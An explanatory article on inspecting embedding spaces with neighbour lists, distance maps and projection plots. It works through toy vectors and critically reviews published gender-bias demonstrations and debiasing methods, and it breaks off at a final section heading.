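# Inspecting Embedding Spaces for Bias and Clusters with Interactive Plots, Distance Maps and Neighbour Lists

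## Embeddings and three ways of looking at them

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model assigns to an item such as a word, sentence, photograph or song. The numbers work as coordinates, so each item becomes a point (or, equivalently, an arrow from the origin to that point) in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A good model puts items with similar meaning or use close together. Search engines and recommendation systems rely on this when they turn a query into a vector and fetch nearby items. Text embeddings usually have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, according to *LDIR* (2025), a paper that proposes shorter and more readable ones. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that places text, images, audio and video in a single space of 3,072 dimensions.

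Nobody can picture 3,072 dimensions, so people who want to know what a model has learned use reduced views: they list the items nearest to a chosen one, colour a grid of the distances between all pairs in a small set, or flatten the points onto a plot. They look for groupings and for unwanted associations, such as a job title that lies nearer to "woman" than to "man". How reliable each view is for either purpose depends on what it keeps and discards, and on where the numbers come from.

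### How a model learns the numbers

Linguists in the 1950s proposed that words which appear in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. Word embeddings use this idea to represent words as vectors, or lists of numbers. *Word Embeddings* (Rettenmeier, 2020), a thesis on how stable these vectors are, describes word2vec, the program that made them popular in 2013. In its most studied version, word2vec goes through a large body of text one word at a time. It uses the current word's vector to predict the surrounding words, typically the five before and the five after, then adjusts the vectors slightly to improve the prediction. The predicted probability of a neighbour grows with the dot product of the two words' vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results). Checking every prediction against the whole vocabulary would take too long, so the program draws a handful of random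 "noise" words. It moves the current word's vector towards that of its real neighbour and away from those of the noise words.

During training, word2vec gives each word two vectors, one for its role as the current word and one for its role as a neighbour, and it discards the neighbour vectors afterwards. The current-word vectors for "cat" and "dog" can therefore end up close together even if the words never share a sentence, because both are trained to predict neighbours like "fed" and "vet". GloVe, a rival method from 2014, first counts how often each pair of words occurs near each other in the whole corpus, then fits vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of those counts, with a correction for each word.

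Neither program receives definitions. Both record the contexts in which a word appears, and these don't always reflect its meaning. A Google course exercise gives the example of a set of word2vec vectors in which "iii" is closer to "iv" than to "third", because Roman numerals appear in different contexts from ordinal words.

Newer models learn mainly from matched pairs. Typical pairs, as *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) lists them, are the title and body of a web page, the title and abstract of a scientific paper, or a question and its answer on a forum. Training pulls the two halves of a pair together and pushes mismatched halves apart. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, give the details for a small open model from Google. A neural network produces a vector for each fragment of the input; the model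 averages these, maps the average to 768 numbers and scales the result to length 1. For each query in a training batch, the loss function takes e^(s/τ) for the correct match, where s is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and τ is a constant, and divides it by the sum of the same quantity over the correct match and the wrong candidates. The loss is minus the logarithm of that fraction, so it falls as the match moves closer and the others move away. (Part of the training also copies the vectors of the larger Gemini model.)

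An embedding model learns what counts as similar from its training pairs. A model trained on many questions paired with their answers will put a question near its answer, even when they share almost no words. Clusters and neighbour lists therefore reflect the choice of training pairs as well as the texts themselves.

### Why a single coordinate usually means nothing

It would be convenient if the 17th number in every vector stood for something, say size or politeness. Usually it doesn't, and a very small example is enough to see why. Warmerdam, Kober and Tatman (2020), in *Going Beyond T-SNE*, present whatlies, a Python toolkit for inspecting embeddings, and illustrate it with four invented vectors of two numbers each:

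- man (0.5, 0.1)
- woman (0.5, 0.6)
- king (0.7, 0.33)
- queen (0.7, 0.9)

Here the second number seems to track gender, because it is higher for "woman" than for "man" and higher for "queen" than for "king". Rotating the whole plane by 90 degrees moves "man" to (−0.1, 0.5) and "woman" to (−0.6, 0.5), so the two words now differ in the first number instead of the second. The distances and angles between the four words stay the same.

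The same holds in hundreds of dimensions. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves that a prediction model using embeddings of categories gives identical predictions if the vectors are rotated and the matching rotation is applied to the weights that multiply them. Training therefore produces an arbitrary orientation. Rettenmeier ran word2vec 128 times on shuffled copies of the English Wikipedia. Each run produced a different orientation, but the cosine between "cat" and "dog" hardly changed (0.6805, 0.6840 and 0.6782 in the first three runs). *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that words for positive feelings may well lie together in such a space, but no single coordinate is likely to describe positive feeling. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites an experiment by Takeshita and colleagues in which randomly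 deleting up to half of the coordinates only slightly reduced performance in search and classification, which is consistent with the information being spread thinly over all the coordinates.

Some embeddings have coordinates that can be interpreted individually. In a plain word count, each coordinate is the frequency of one word. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) uses embeddings in which each coordinate is the answer to a yes/no question about the text. Models like EmbeddingGemma 2 fall in between. They are trained so that the first 128, 256 or 512 numbers can be used as a shorter embedding, which means the order of the coordinates matters, but no individual number has a label. In other embeddings, only the relations between vectors can be interpreted.

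### Distances, lists, maps and plots

The most common measure of such a relation is cosine distance. For two vectors u and v it is

1 − (u·v) / (|u| |v|),

where |u| is the length of u. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they stand at a right angle and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Length plays no part. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points, the square root of the summed squared differences, and there length does count. If all vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both measures rank neighbours identically. For vectors of unequal length the rankings can disagree.

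Neither measure has a universal scale. Schechter Vera and colleagues note that embeddings often lie in a narrow cone, and their training includes a term that spreads the vectors out. In a narrow cone, even unrelated items have a small cosine distance. A distance of 0.3 may therefore be close in one model and ordinary in another, so it is safest to compare distances within a single space.

A neighbour list gives the k items closest to a query item, ranked by distance. The choice of k can change what a reader learns. In Google's exercise, which uses 10,000 word2vec vectors, the first several neighbours of "orange" are other colours. "Juice" comes 14th, "prince" 17th (as in Prince of Orange) and "peel" 18th. Someone who asked for ten neighbours would conclude that the model represented "orange" only as a colour. Word2vec has one vector for all of a word's senses, so the contexts in which the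 word appears most often determine its nearest neighbours.

A distance map is a grid with the same items along both sides. The colour of the cell in row i and column j shows the distance between items i and j. The map covers every pair of the chosen items but doesn't show the rest of the space. The number of different pairs grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for 100 items.

A projection plot is a scatterplot in two or three dimensions that a program computes from the full vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which the data vary most and draws the cloud's shadow on those. t-SNE and UMAP do without a fixed direction of view and move the points about on the page. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 researchers, explain both methods as a system of forces: points that are neighbours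 in the original data attract each other, all points repel each other, and the program stops when these balance. UMAP uses the stronger attraction and so draws tighter clumps. (The review, like much of the statistics literature, uses "embedding" for the flat plot itself. Here the word always means the original vector.)

The methods can give very different plots of the same data. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a 768-dimensional vector. t-SNE and UMAP produced many clumps that matched topics such as video games and mathematics, whereas PCA produced a fuzzy cloud. The two directions in the PCA plot accounted for only 6.6% of the variance.

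It is also possible to choose an axis by hand. To place a word with vector w on an axis a, Warmerdam and colleagues compute

(w·a) / (a·a).

The result is 1 for the axis vector a itself and 0 for any word whose vector is at a right angle to it. The axis can be a single word's vector or the difference between two, such as woman minus man. Two such axes give a scatterplot with named directions, which neither t-SNE nor UMAP can produce.

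### Four words in every view

The toy vectors are small enough to work through by hand. Take "king" and "man". Their dot product is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.1 = 0.383, their lengths are 0.774 and 0.510, and the cosine is 0.383 / (0.774 × 0.510), or about 0.971. The cosine distance is therefore about 0.029. The same sum for every pair gives the full distance map:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
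| **man** | 0 | 0.222 | 0.029 | 0.243 |
| **woman** | 0.222 | 0 | 0.093 | 0.001 |
| **king** | 0.029 | 0.093 | 0 | 0.108 |
| **queen** | 0.243 | 0.001 | 0.108 | 0 |

The neighbour list of "king" is the "king" row of the distance map, sorted from smallest to largest: man (0.03), woman (0.09), queen (0.11). "Queen" comes last, which might surprise a reader who expected the two royal words to be close. The map also shows that "woman" and "queen" point in almost exactly the same direction, which a list for "king" cannot show. If the map were coloured, the four words would form two blocks, man with king and woman with queen.

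A scatterplot can show these words without flattening, since each vector has only two numbers. It can still mislead, because readers judge straight-line distance. On the page, "woman" is slightly closer to "king" (0.336) than to "queen" (0.361), but by cosine distance it is much closer to "queen". Warmerdam and colleagues draw the words as arrows from the origin, which makes the angles visible, but most plots of large collections show only dots.

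If we reduce the plane to one dimension, PCA picks the line that keeps the most variance, here 92%, and puts "man" at −0.39, "king" at −0.13, "woman" at 0.10 and "queen" at 0.43. The nearest word to "king" is now "woman", though in the original plane it was "man" by either measure of distance, so losing 8% of the variance was enough to change the nearest neighbour. In the Wikipedia plot, PCA left out more than 93%. Google's exercise warns that nearest neighbours in the full space may also appear farther apart in its three-dimensional view.

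The chosen axis, woman minus man, is (0, 0.5), so a·a = 0.25. The formula gives "king" a score of (0.33 × 0.5) / 0.25 = 0.66, compared with 0.2 for "man", 1.2 for "woman" and 1.8 for "queen". The midpoint between "man" and "woman" is 0.7, so "king" looks almost neutral, even though it was three times closer to "man" than to "woman" in the neighbour list. The results differ because the formula gives a longer vector a larger score, while cosine distance ignores length. When all four vectors are rescaled to length 1 and the axis is recomputed, "man" scores −0.5, "woman" 0.5 and "king" −0.14, which is clearly on the male side.

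These readings are all arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. The list ranks the words near one word, the map compares every pair in a chosen set, the PCA line shows the largest overall variation, and the hand-made axis sorts words by one contrast that someone chose. Readers make mistakes when they use the result from one view to answer a question that calls for another.

### What "bias" means here

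In most work on embeddings, bias means that a term which should be neutral lies closer to one social group than to another. The definition goes back to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), in which Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles. They point out that "nurse" being closer to "woman" than to "man" suggests bias. Its closeness to "woman" alone proves little, since it is also fairly close to "man" and all three words refer to humans.

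Deciding which associations count as bias requires a judgement. Bolukbasi and colleagues set aside words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", and look for bias only in the rest. By this rule, the toy space is not biased for placing "king" closer to "man" than to "woman", but it would be if it did the same with "doctor". They also describe indirect bias, where two neutral words lie close together because of gender. For example, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", possibly because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations.

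If all vectors have length 1, a word's score on the axis, w·(woman − man), is exactly the cosine between w and "woman" minus the cosine between w and "man", so a score of zero means w is equally close to both words. Hardly any real word will score exactly zero. Chance alone can be expected to produce a slight lean, so a single unequal pair of distances is weak evidence of bias until someone compares it with other words or averages over lists of words for each group.

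An embedding can also capture a bias that simple counting would miss. Bolukbasi and colleagues observe that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because people tend not to mention the gender they expect. A count of adjacent words would therefore make nursing look like a male job. The word vector for "nurse" still lies closer to the female side, since it reflects all the contexts where the word appears.

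Bias in an embedding is distinct from harm in an application. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) uses the standard terms "intrinsic bias" for bias in a model's internal representations and "extrinsic bias" for bias in the outputs and decisions of a system built on the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how intrinsic bias could lead to extrinsic bias. In it, a university directory has 127 pages for computer science doctoral students that are nearly identical except for the names. If the vectors put "computer programmer" closer to "John" than to "Mary", a search engine that uses them could rank John's page above Mary's.

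Whether this happens in practice seems to depend on how directly the application uses the distances. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) raised and lowered the bias in English and Spanish word vectors. They trained systems on those vectors to detect hate speech or, in English, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They then measured how much each system's performance differed between groups. Across hundreds of models, they found no reliable correlation between bias in the vectors and bias in the results, and in some conditions the correlation was negative.

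Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, found the opposite for models that match images with text. In one of their experiments, they scored each photograph of a face by how much closer its vector lay to 25 pleasant words than to 25 unpleasant ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 text items closest to the photograph, and averaged human ratings of how pleasant those words were. Over 114 analyses of this general kind, the association scores and the retrieval outcomes had an average correlation of 0.83. Part of that correlation is nearly guaranteed, because both numbers come from the same distances. Ghate and colleagues reply that it varied considerably between social groups, which would not happen if it were simply true by construction. The two findings are compatible, because retrieval returns the neighbour list itself,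 whereas a separately trained classifier can learn to ignore a bias in the vectors or add one of its own.

Chat models show a related gap. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight recent language models to guess social status from Chilean surnames, and then to score applicants whose files were identical except for the name. The study tested the models' answers, so it has no direct bearing on distances between vectors. Seven models gave elite surnames a significantly higher probability of high status than common ones, by up to 62 percentage points. In the scoring task, five models showed practically no difference (within a tenth of a standard deviation), and the strength of a model's association did not reliably predict its decisions. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Still, an application is worth testing whether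 its neighbour lists are lopsided or balanced.

### What users wanted from a tool

The best-known program for looking at embeddings is the Embedding Projector, a free web application that Google released in December 2016. Before building it, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues informally interviewed engineers and researchers at Google and looked at how people used the company's existing internal tools. Their paper, *Embedding Projector* (2016), reports three tasks that came up repeatedly.

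Many users wanted to check the neighbours of a particular point. Someone who has built an embedding of songs might want to see "Whole Lotta Love" near "Stairway to Heaven", but not near "Let It Go". Several wanted to find large clusters and see the overall shape of the space. Users also thought it worthwhile to find meaningful directions, like the difference between "man" and "woman", and Smilkov and colleagues knew of no existing tool that helped with this. They don't say how many people they interviewed, and all the interviewees worked at one technology company, so the list covers only what some specialists asked for in 2016, though it is still a good description of what such tools do.

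The Embedding Projector supports each of these tasks. Clicking a point lists its nearest neighbours, with distances calculated from the full vectors, and highlights them in the plot. If a listed neighbour lights up on the far side of the plot, the plot has distorted the distance between them. Users can look for clusters with PCA and t-SNE. To examine a direction, they type two search terms, and the program averages the points that match each term and uses the difference between the averages as an axis. *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, 2016) gives an example from 35,000 phrases common in emails, in which the 100 nearest neighbours of "See attachments." are spread between "yeah" on the left and "yes" on the right, roughly from casual to formal. The Projector has no distance map, so users who want one need a toolkit like whatlies.

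Unlike a static plot, an interactive one lets a user zoom, rotate, search for an item by name and, most importantly, select a subset and project it again. Zooming only enlarges the existing layout and its distortions, whereas a new PCA on the subset finds the directions along which those points differ most. These may be quite different from the directions that dominate the whole collection. For example, two kinds of invoice that overlap in a plot of all emails could separate when only the invoices are projected. However, a user who tries enough subsets and axes will eventually find a pattern that looks meaningful but may be due to chance.

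More recent tools add information from outside the vectors. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source program from Apple that links the plot to charts and a table of the underlying records. In the paper's example, a plot of 196,630 wine reviews, a user can colour the points by country, filter them by price or score, and read the review behind an outlier. This makes it much easier to find out what a clump of points contains. Ren and colleagues compared the program's features with those of five other tools and measured its drawing speed, but left a user study for later. Their evidence therefore covers what analysts can do with the program, but not whether it helps them reach better conclusions.

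## Demonstrations on hand-picked words

Many of the published pictures of bias in an embedding space come from people presenting a new tool. They pick words they expect to be revealing, plot them and describe what appears. Warmerdam and colleagues do this in the whatlies paper, and they print much of their code, so readers can check the example step by step to see how much it shows.

### A map of differences

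The bias example is a distance map in which each row represents the difference between two word vectors. Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives an arrow from the first word to the second. Among the four toy words, queen minus king is (0, 0.57), which points the same way as woman minus man, so the cosine distance between the two differences is 0. The real map uses three differences from a large English model in spaCy, a popular language-processing library: nurse minus doctor, nurse minus surgeon, and woman minus man.

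If nursing were not gendered in this embedding space, the vector from "doctor" to "nurse" should be roughly perpendicular to the vector from "man" to "woman", with a cosine distance near 1.0. Warmerdam and colleagues report that their map does not show this pattern, which they interpret as a sign of gender bias.

Some of the similarity on the map has nothing to do with gender, though. The first two arrows run from "doctor" and "surgeon" to "nurse", so the angle between them is the angle at "nurse" in the triangle formed by the three words. If the words are equally far apart, that angle is 60 degrees and the cosine distance is 0.5, in any number of dimensions. "Doctor" and "surgeon" are presumably closer to each other than to "nurse", which makes the angle smaller. If they were half as far from each other as from "nurse", the cosine distance would be 0.125. Arrows from "doctor" and "surgeon"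 to an unrelated word such as "giraffe" would be similar for the same reason.

The two remaining cells compare woman minus man with each of the nurse arrows. Neither comparison involves a shared word, so both could be evidence of bias, but the two nurse arrows are so similar that the cells provide nearly the same evidence.

The figure's caption refers to she minus he and nurse minus physician, but the printed code computes neither difference. The figure probably came from a longer list of pairs, and a reader can't redraw it from the paper.

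### Pairs that should not match

The three-row map also includes no unrelated word pairs to compare its distances with. If word vectors pointed in random directions in 300 dimensions, unrelated pairs would have cosine distances around 1.0, with about two thirds between 0.94 and 1.06. Real word vectors aren't spread evenly, so the typical distance between unrelated words in a particular space can only be found by measuring some pairs.

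whatlies' *Debiasing Projections*, a page of the tool's documentation, does this. It repeats the exercise with vectors from fastText, a successor to word2vec, and adds pairs like dog minus firehydrant and carpet minus leg. Rasa's *Measuring Bias*, a lesson from the company where whatlies began, has 22 pairs:

- 5 stereotyped pairs, such as sewing minus carpentry
- 8 pairs in which gender is part of the meaning, such as sister minus brother
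- 9 supposedly random pairs, such as coffee minus milk

A map of all 22 pairs has 231 different cells, but only some are relevant to bias. The relevant cells are the 40 that compare a stereotyped pair with a gender pair and the 72 that compare a random pair with a gender pair. If the 40 are further from 1.0 than the 72, the stereotyped pairs have a gender component that the random pairs lack. Neither page calculates this, so the reader has to judge it from the colours.

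Even the random pairs are weak controls. A nurse differs from a doctor in rank, pay and training as well as in stereotype, and dog minus firehydrant doesn't control for any of these differences. Nurse minus receptionist would be more informative. Both jobs have female associations, so the difference should be roughly perpendicular to woman minus man. Deputy minus director would test whether a difference in rank is enough to produce the effect. Control pairs also have no natural order, and swapping the two words turns a distance of 0.9 into 1.1, so only the size of the departure from 1.0 matters.

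SemBias, a standard test, has built-in controls against which stereotyped choices can be measured. Each of its 440 questions offers four word pairs: one in which gender is part of the meaning (headmaster and headmistress), one stereotyped pair (manager and secretary) and two with no gender relation (such as treble and bass). The program picks the pair whose vector difference is most similar to he minus she. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. The program picked the definitional pair 80.2% of the time, the stereotyped pair 10.9% and one of the two unrelated pairs 8.9%. It therefore picked each unrelated pair about 4.5% of the time on average, and the stereotyped pair roughly two and a half times as often. The questions recombine only 20 stereotyped pairs, so a few words could account for much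 of that gap.

### Taking the gender axis out

Warmerdam and colleagues next try to repair the space. They average three differences (man minus woman, king minus queen, father minus mother) into one axis a, and replace each vector w with

w − ((w·a) / (a·a)) a,

which is w without its component along a. This is the central step of the debiasing method that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed. If we apply it to the toy words, with woman minus man as the axis, "man" and "woman" both land on (0.5, 0) and "king" and "queen" on (0.7, 0). The gender difference has gone, but all four words now point in the same direction, because a plane has only one dimension left after losing one. A space of 300 dimensions keeps 299.

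They report that some of the spurious similarities have disappeared on the second map. Some of this was bound to happen, because no vector has a component along the axis any more and so no two can be similar because of it. The documentation of Responsibly, a Python library for examining bias, gives an extreme example in which debiasing a word2vec model lowers its direct bias score from 0.073 to about 0.000000002. Because this score depends on the removed axis, it confirms that the subtraction worked but can't be used to judge the rest of the space.

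A neighbour list is a more independent check, because it uses all the remaining dimensions. Warmerdam and colleagues give one for "maid":

| Neighbour of "maid" | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| maids | 0.1829 | 0.1816 |
| housekeeper | 0.2200 | 0.2188 |
| maidservant | 0.3771 | 0.3768 |
| butler | 0.3823 | 0.3642 |
| mistress | 0.3967 | 0.3955 |
| servant | 0.4011 | 0.3825 |

They conclude that the two neighbourhoods are almost equivalent, and cite Gonen and Goldberg's finding that bias remains measurable after this kind of debiasing. The small changes are in the expected direction, though. "Butler" and "servant" each move about 0.018 closer to "maid", roughly fifteen times as far as "mistress", and "butler" now ranks above "maidservant" as a neighbour.

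Removing the gender axis moved "maid" and "mistress" slightly closer together, so their closeness must come from other directions. Those directions may contain more information about gender, or they may reflect texts about households in which a mistress employs a maid. "Maid" is a poor word for testing which explanation is right, because it refers to a woman more or less by definition.

The whatlies documentation includes a stronger test. A classifier trained to tell male words from female ones by their fastText vectors got 90% of 209 new words right. After the man–woman axis was removed, a newly trained classifier still got 83% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. Most of the gender information evidently lay outside that axis. Because the word lists consist of gendered words, the test measures how incomplete the removal was, but not whether stereotypes about neutral words survived.

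*VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021) animates the same subtraction. The user starts with a PCA plot of chosen words. The program rotates the view until the gender direction is horizontal, moves every point sideways until they all line up vertically, and then draws a new PCA plot of the remaining variation. Every view is linear, because t-SNE would bend the straight directions along which the words move, and the user could no longer see what the method does.

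VERB also lets users change how the program estimates the gender direction. Averaging three word pairs, as in whatlies, is one of many methods, and the choice affects the results. Rathore and colleagues scored the association between gender and stereotyped adjectives on a standard scale where 0 means no association. The score was 1.59 at the start, 1.17 after they removed a direction found by PCA, and 0.90 after they removed one optimised for the purpose.

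The most striking picture from Rathore and colleagues shows the space after hard debiasing, the full method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which also places neutral words at equal distances from the two members of pairs like "boy" and "girl". "Receptionist" is still close to "homemaker", and "lawyer" to "engineer". Rathore and colleagues see this as leftover bias, since anyone who knows that homemakers are stereotypically female could guess the same of receptionists. That may be right, but lawyers and engineers also share long degrees and professional licences, so the two words might be neighbours even in a space without stereotypes.

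Another example from Rathore and colleagues shows how easily an axis can produce an apparent bias. They form a royalty direction from "king" and "queen" against "man" and "woman", and place seven adjectives along it. "Majestic", "fancy" and "important" fall on the royal side, and "plain", "obnoxious", "considerate" and "attentive" fall on the common side. They call this royalty bias. But "majestic" falls on the royal side because of what it means, and it's hard to tell whether the other six form a pattern because there are so few adjectives and they were chosen by hand.

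### How the choice of word decides the result

Kumar, Bhotia and Kumar (2020), in *Fair Embedding Engine*, describe their Python library as a common framework for debiasing methods, bias scores and plots. A user who enters a word gets its score on the gender direction, the share of its neighbours that seem to be close because of gender, and a t-SNE plot of the nearest 50 words coloured by their own gender scores (Fair Embedding Engine, *Source code for fee.reports.word_report*). The colours come from the full vectors, so they stay correct even where the plot distorts the layout.

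The library's paper contains no results for a particular embedding, but the same three researchers and a colleague had published some in the paper with the SemBias test. They list the ranks of selected neighbours in GloVe, before and after hard debiasing:

| Word | Neighbour | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | woman | 25 | 144 |
| nurse | mother | 27 | 71 |
| nurse | midwife | 2 | 3 |
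| farmer | son | 21 | 84 |
| farmer | man | 51 | 50 |
| socialite | businesswoman | 1 | 1 |
| socialite | heiress | 2 | 2 |

The choice of word can make the same method, applied to the same vectors, look like a success (the first row) or a failure ("socialite"). Kumar and colleagues selected these words because their neighbourhoods looked especially gendered, which makes sense for an illustration but provides only weak evidence about ordinary words. Ranks can also make words seem farther apart than they are. The vocabulary has 322,636 words, so at rank 144 "woman" is still closer to "nurse" than more than 99.9% of them are.

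### Clusters of sentences

Warmerdam and colleagues' second demonstration is about clusters. They embed example sentences from three intent classes (an intent is what a chatbot user wants, such as to book a table) with spaCy and with ConveRT, a model designed for dialogue. In the scatterplots, the ConveRT embeddings form three fairly tight groups, while the boundaries between the classes are hard to see in the spaCy embeddings. The distance maps show the same difference. ConveRT's map has a distinct block for each class, while in spaCy's map the distances within a class differ less from those between classes.

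This demonstration is sounder than the one about nurses because it compares two models on the same sentences. The map uses the full vectors, so it confirms that the clusters in the plot are not just a product of reducing the vectors to two dimensions. However, the blocks in the map stand out only when sentences of the same class are in adjacent rows, so the person drawing it has to know the classes beforehand. Warmerdam and colleagues expected ConveRT to do better, given its purpose, and offer the example as a quick way to check. To find out how much better, they could have calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.

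### Axes with names

Other tools let the user express a question as two or more axes. In Parallax, a program from Uber's AI laboratory, the user writes a formula for each axis. Molino, Wang and Zhang (2019) use it to plot professions by their similarity to the average of "he" and "him" on one axis and to the average of "she" and "her" on the other. A word on the diagonal is equally similar to both. With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news text, "nurse", "dancer" and "maid" lie closest to the female axis, and "boss", "captain" and "commander" lie closest to the male axis.

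Named axes, unlike the axes of a PCA plot, mean the same thing in two different spaces. Molino and colleagues use this to compare the Wikipedia vectors with a set trained on two billion tweets, drawing a line between each profession's positions in the two sets. "Doctor" and "chef" are closer to the male axis in the Twitter vectors, while "dancer" and "secretary" are closer to the diagonal. So the Twitter vectors look more stereotyped for some jobs and less for others. But the plot leaves out lines shorter than 0.05, and any word's position will differ somewhat between two sets of vectors. Molino and colleagues say that further analysis, such as a permutation test, would be needed to establish that the shifts are significant, and that the plot can suggest which words to test.

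A scatterplot has room for two or three such axes. Ghai, Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *WordBias*, wanted five (gender, race, religion, age and wealth), so they draw them as parallel vertical lines. Each word becomes a zigzag that crosses every line at the height of its score, which is

cosine distance(w, g₁) − cosine distance(w, g₂),

where g₁ and g₂ are the average vectors of two lists of words, one for each group. By selecting the ends of several lines at once, a user finds words that lean towards all the chosen groups. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the words that lean Black, Muslim and male include "gun", "thugs", "bribes" and "assassination". Those that lean young, Christian and male include "career", "brilliant" and "superb".

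The contrast is disturbing, and it would be hard to dismiss as an accident of word choice because the program searched 50,000 words, but chance alone could also fill these lists. A word qualifies if it is in the top quarter of its side on each line. If half of all words fall on each side and the lines are unrelated, an eighth of the vocabulary qualifies on any one line, and about 100 words qualify on three lines by chance. Every combination of three groups will therefore have a list, however weak the associations are. Ghai and colleagues show about twenty words for each group and describe them as some of the more striking ones, so a person made the final selection. They warn that a word with a negligible score can still get a high percentile, and recommend looking at the raw scores too.

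The results also depend on the word lists that define the groups. The age axis rests on ten first names for "young" (such as Taylor and Ethan) and ten for "old" (such as Ruth and Horace). The race axis has only two ends, so the word "asian" comes out as white. WordBias also misses associations specific to a combination of groups. Ghai and colleagues mention hair weaves, which people associate with Black women but not strongly with Black people or women in general.

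### Letting the program choose the words

*Rejecting the gender binary* (Schmidt, 2015) is one of the earliest explorations of this kind and one of the least dependent on hand-picked words. Schmidt trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews from the website RateMyProfessors. He published the blog post in October 2015, about nine months before Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that none of the existing papers on word embeddings had recognised how sexist the embeddings were.

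Schmidt removed two axes, he minus she and man minus woman, using the same subtraction as whatlies. Before the subtraction, the neighbours of "she" included "lady", "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards "he" came first, and "guy" rose from 1,826th place to about sixth. "Professor" replaced "teacher" in the list, because students use the grander title more often for men. The closest neighbour of "bossy" was "pushy" in the original space, and "arrogant" and "cocky" moved up after the subtraction.

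Schmidt then looked for what he called gendered synonyms. His program divided the vocabulary into words that leaned male and words that leaned female, and found each word's closest partner on the other side in the genderless space. In 377 cases, two words were each other's closest partner. The list starts with obvious pairs such as he and she, a sign that the method works, and continues with genius and goddess, surgeon and nurse, cool and sweet, and philosophy and sociology. "Wife" appears on the male side and "husband" on the female side, presumably because the vectors reflect who is mentioned with whom, and students mention a male professor's wife.

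Schmidt didn't need to suspect "genius" in advance, which is a great advantage over a map of three chosen differences. The count of 377 pairs is harder to interpret, because any two large sets of words will contain some mutual closest partners, even if a random direction separates them, and the list does include pairs like "heap" and "piles". Running the same search along a few random directions would show how many pairs to expect without gender. It would also be a useful control for Schmidt's observation that several female-leaning words, among them "unprofessionally" and "unsafe", had no good male counterpart and all matched "inappropriate". He suggests that students have a richer vocabulary for criticising women as unprofessional. He presents the method as a way to understand how gender works in language, and denies that it creates a language without gender.

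### From one example to a rate

All the bias demonstrations so far use models that give each word one fixed vector. Comparable demonstrations on the embedding models of 2025 and 2026 seem scarce. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) still deals with word vectors, and koaning, the maintainer of *whatlies*, archived its code in February 2023 because supporting so many different models had become "a pain". Current models embed whole passages, so somebody who wants to compare "nurse" with "woman" also has to choose by hand whether to submit the bare words or put them into sentences, and which sentences to use.

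A single correctly calculated example can prove that an association exists in a given model. "Woman" is the 25th neighbour of "nurse" in that GloVe space. To learn how common such associations are, we have to count them over the whole vocabulary, including words that nobody would pick as examples. Kumar and colleagues attempted this for about 275,000 words that they treated as neutral. For each word, they took the 100 nearest neighbours and calculated what fraction of each neighbour's similarity to the word disappears when the gender direction is removed from both vectors. They counted a neighbour as gendered if that fraction exceeded a threshold.

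With a threshold of 0.05, gendered neighbours made up 3.8% of the total, in an average that gives extra weight to words that are themselves gendered neighbours of other words. The share was 11.5% with a threshold of 0.03 and 1.5% with 0.07. Gender-driven neighbours are thus a small minority in this space, but their share depends heavily on the threshold. The count also relies on a single gender direction, and the 83% classifier result in fastText suggests that one direction can miss most of the gender information in a space.

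## Controlled measurements of gender bias in neighbours and clusters

Counting gendered neighbours requires a gender direction. The usual method for finding one comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who also asked people to judge the results. Most demonstrations on hand-picked words omit this step.

Their word2vec vectors, trained on Google News articles, have 300 numbers each and cover 3 million words and phrases. They took the 50,000 most frequent and removed any that contained a capital letter, digit or punctuation, or had 20 or more characters, which left 26,377. They then scaled every vector to length 1.

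### Estimating a gender direction

A single pair such as "woman" and "man" gives a noisy axis because words have other uses, as in "oh man!", "man the station" or a law that "grandfathers" an old permit. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, among them she–he, mother–father, gal–guy and Mary–John. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and ran PCA on the ten differences. The first component accounts for most of the variance, and the second for much less. With ten random vectors, the variance declines gradually from one component to the next. The first component from the gender pairs, scaled to length 1, is the gender direction g.

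To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers in the United States for words that are male or female by definition and words that are male or female by stereotype. They kept 100 of each kind and recorded how often a word lay closer to the matching member of a pair. With she–he, this was true of 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. With Mary–John, it was true of 87% of the stereotyped words but only 75% of the definitional ones, so even a sensible pair can be unreliable when used alone.

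### Occupations and generated analogies

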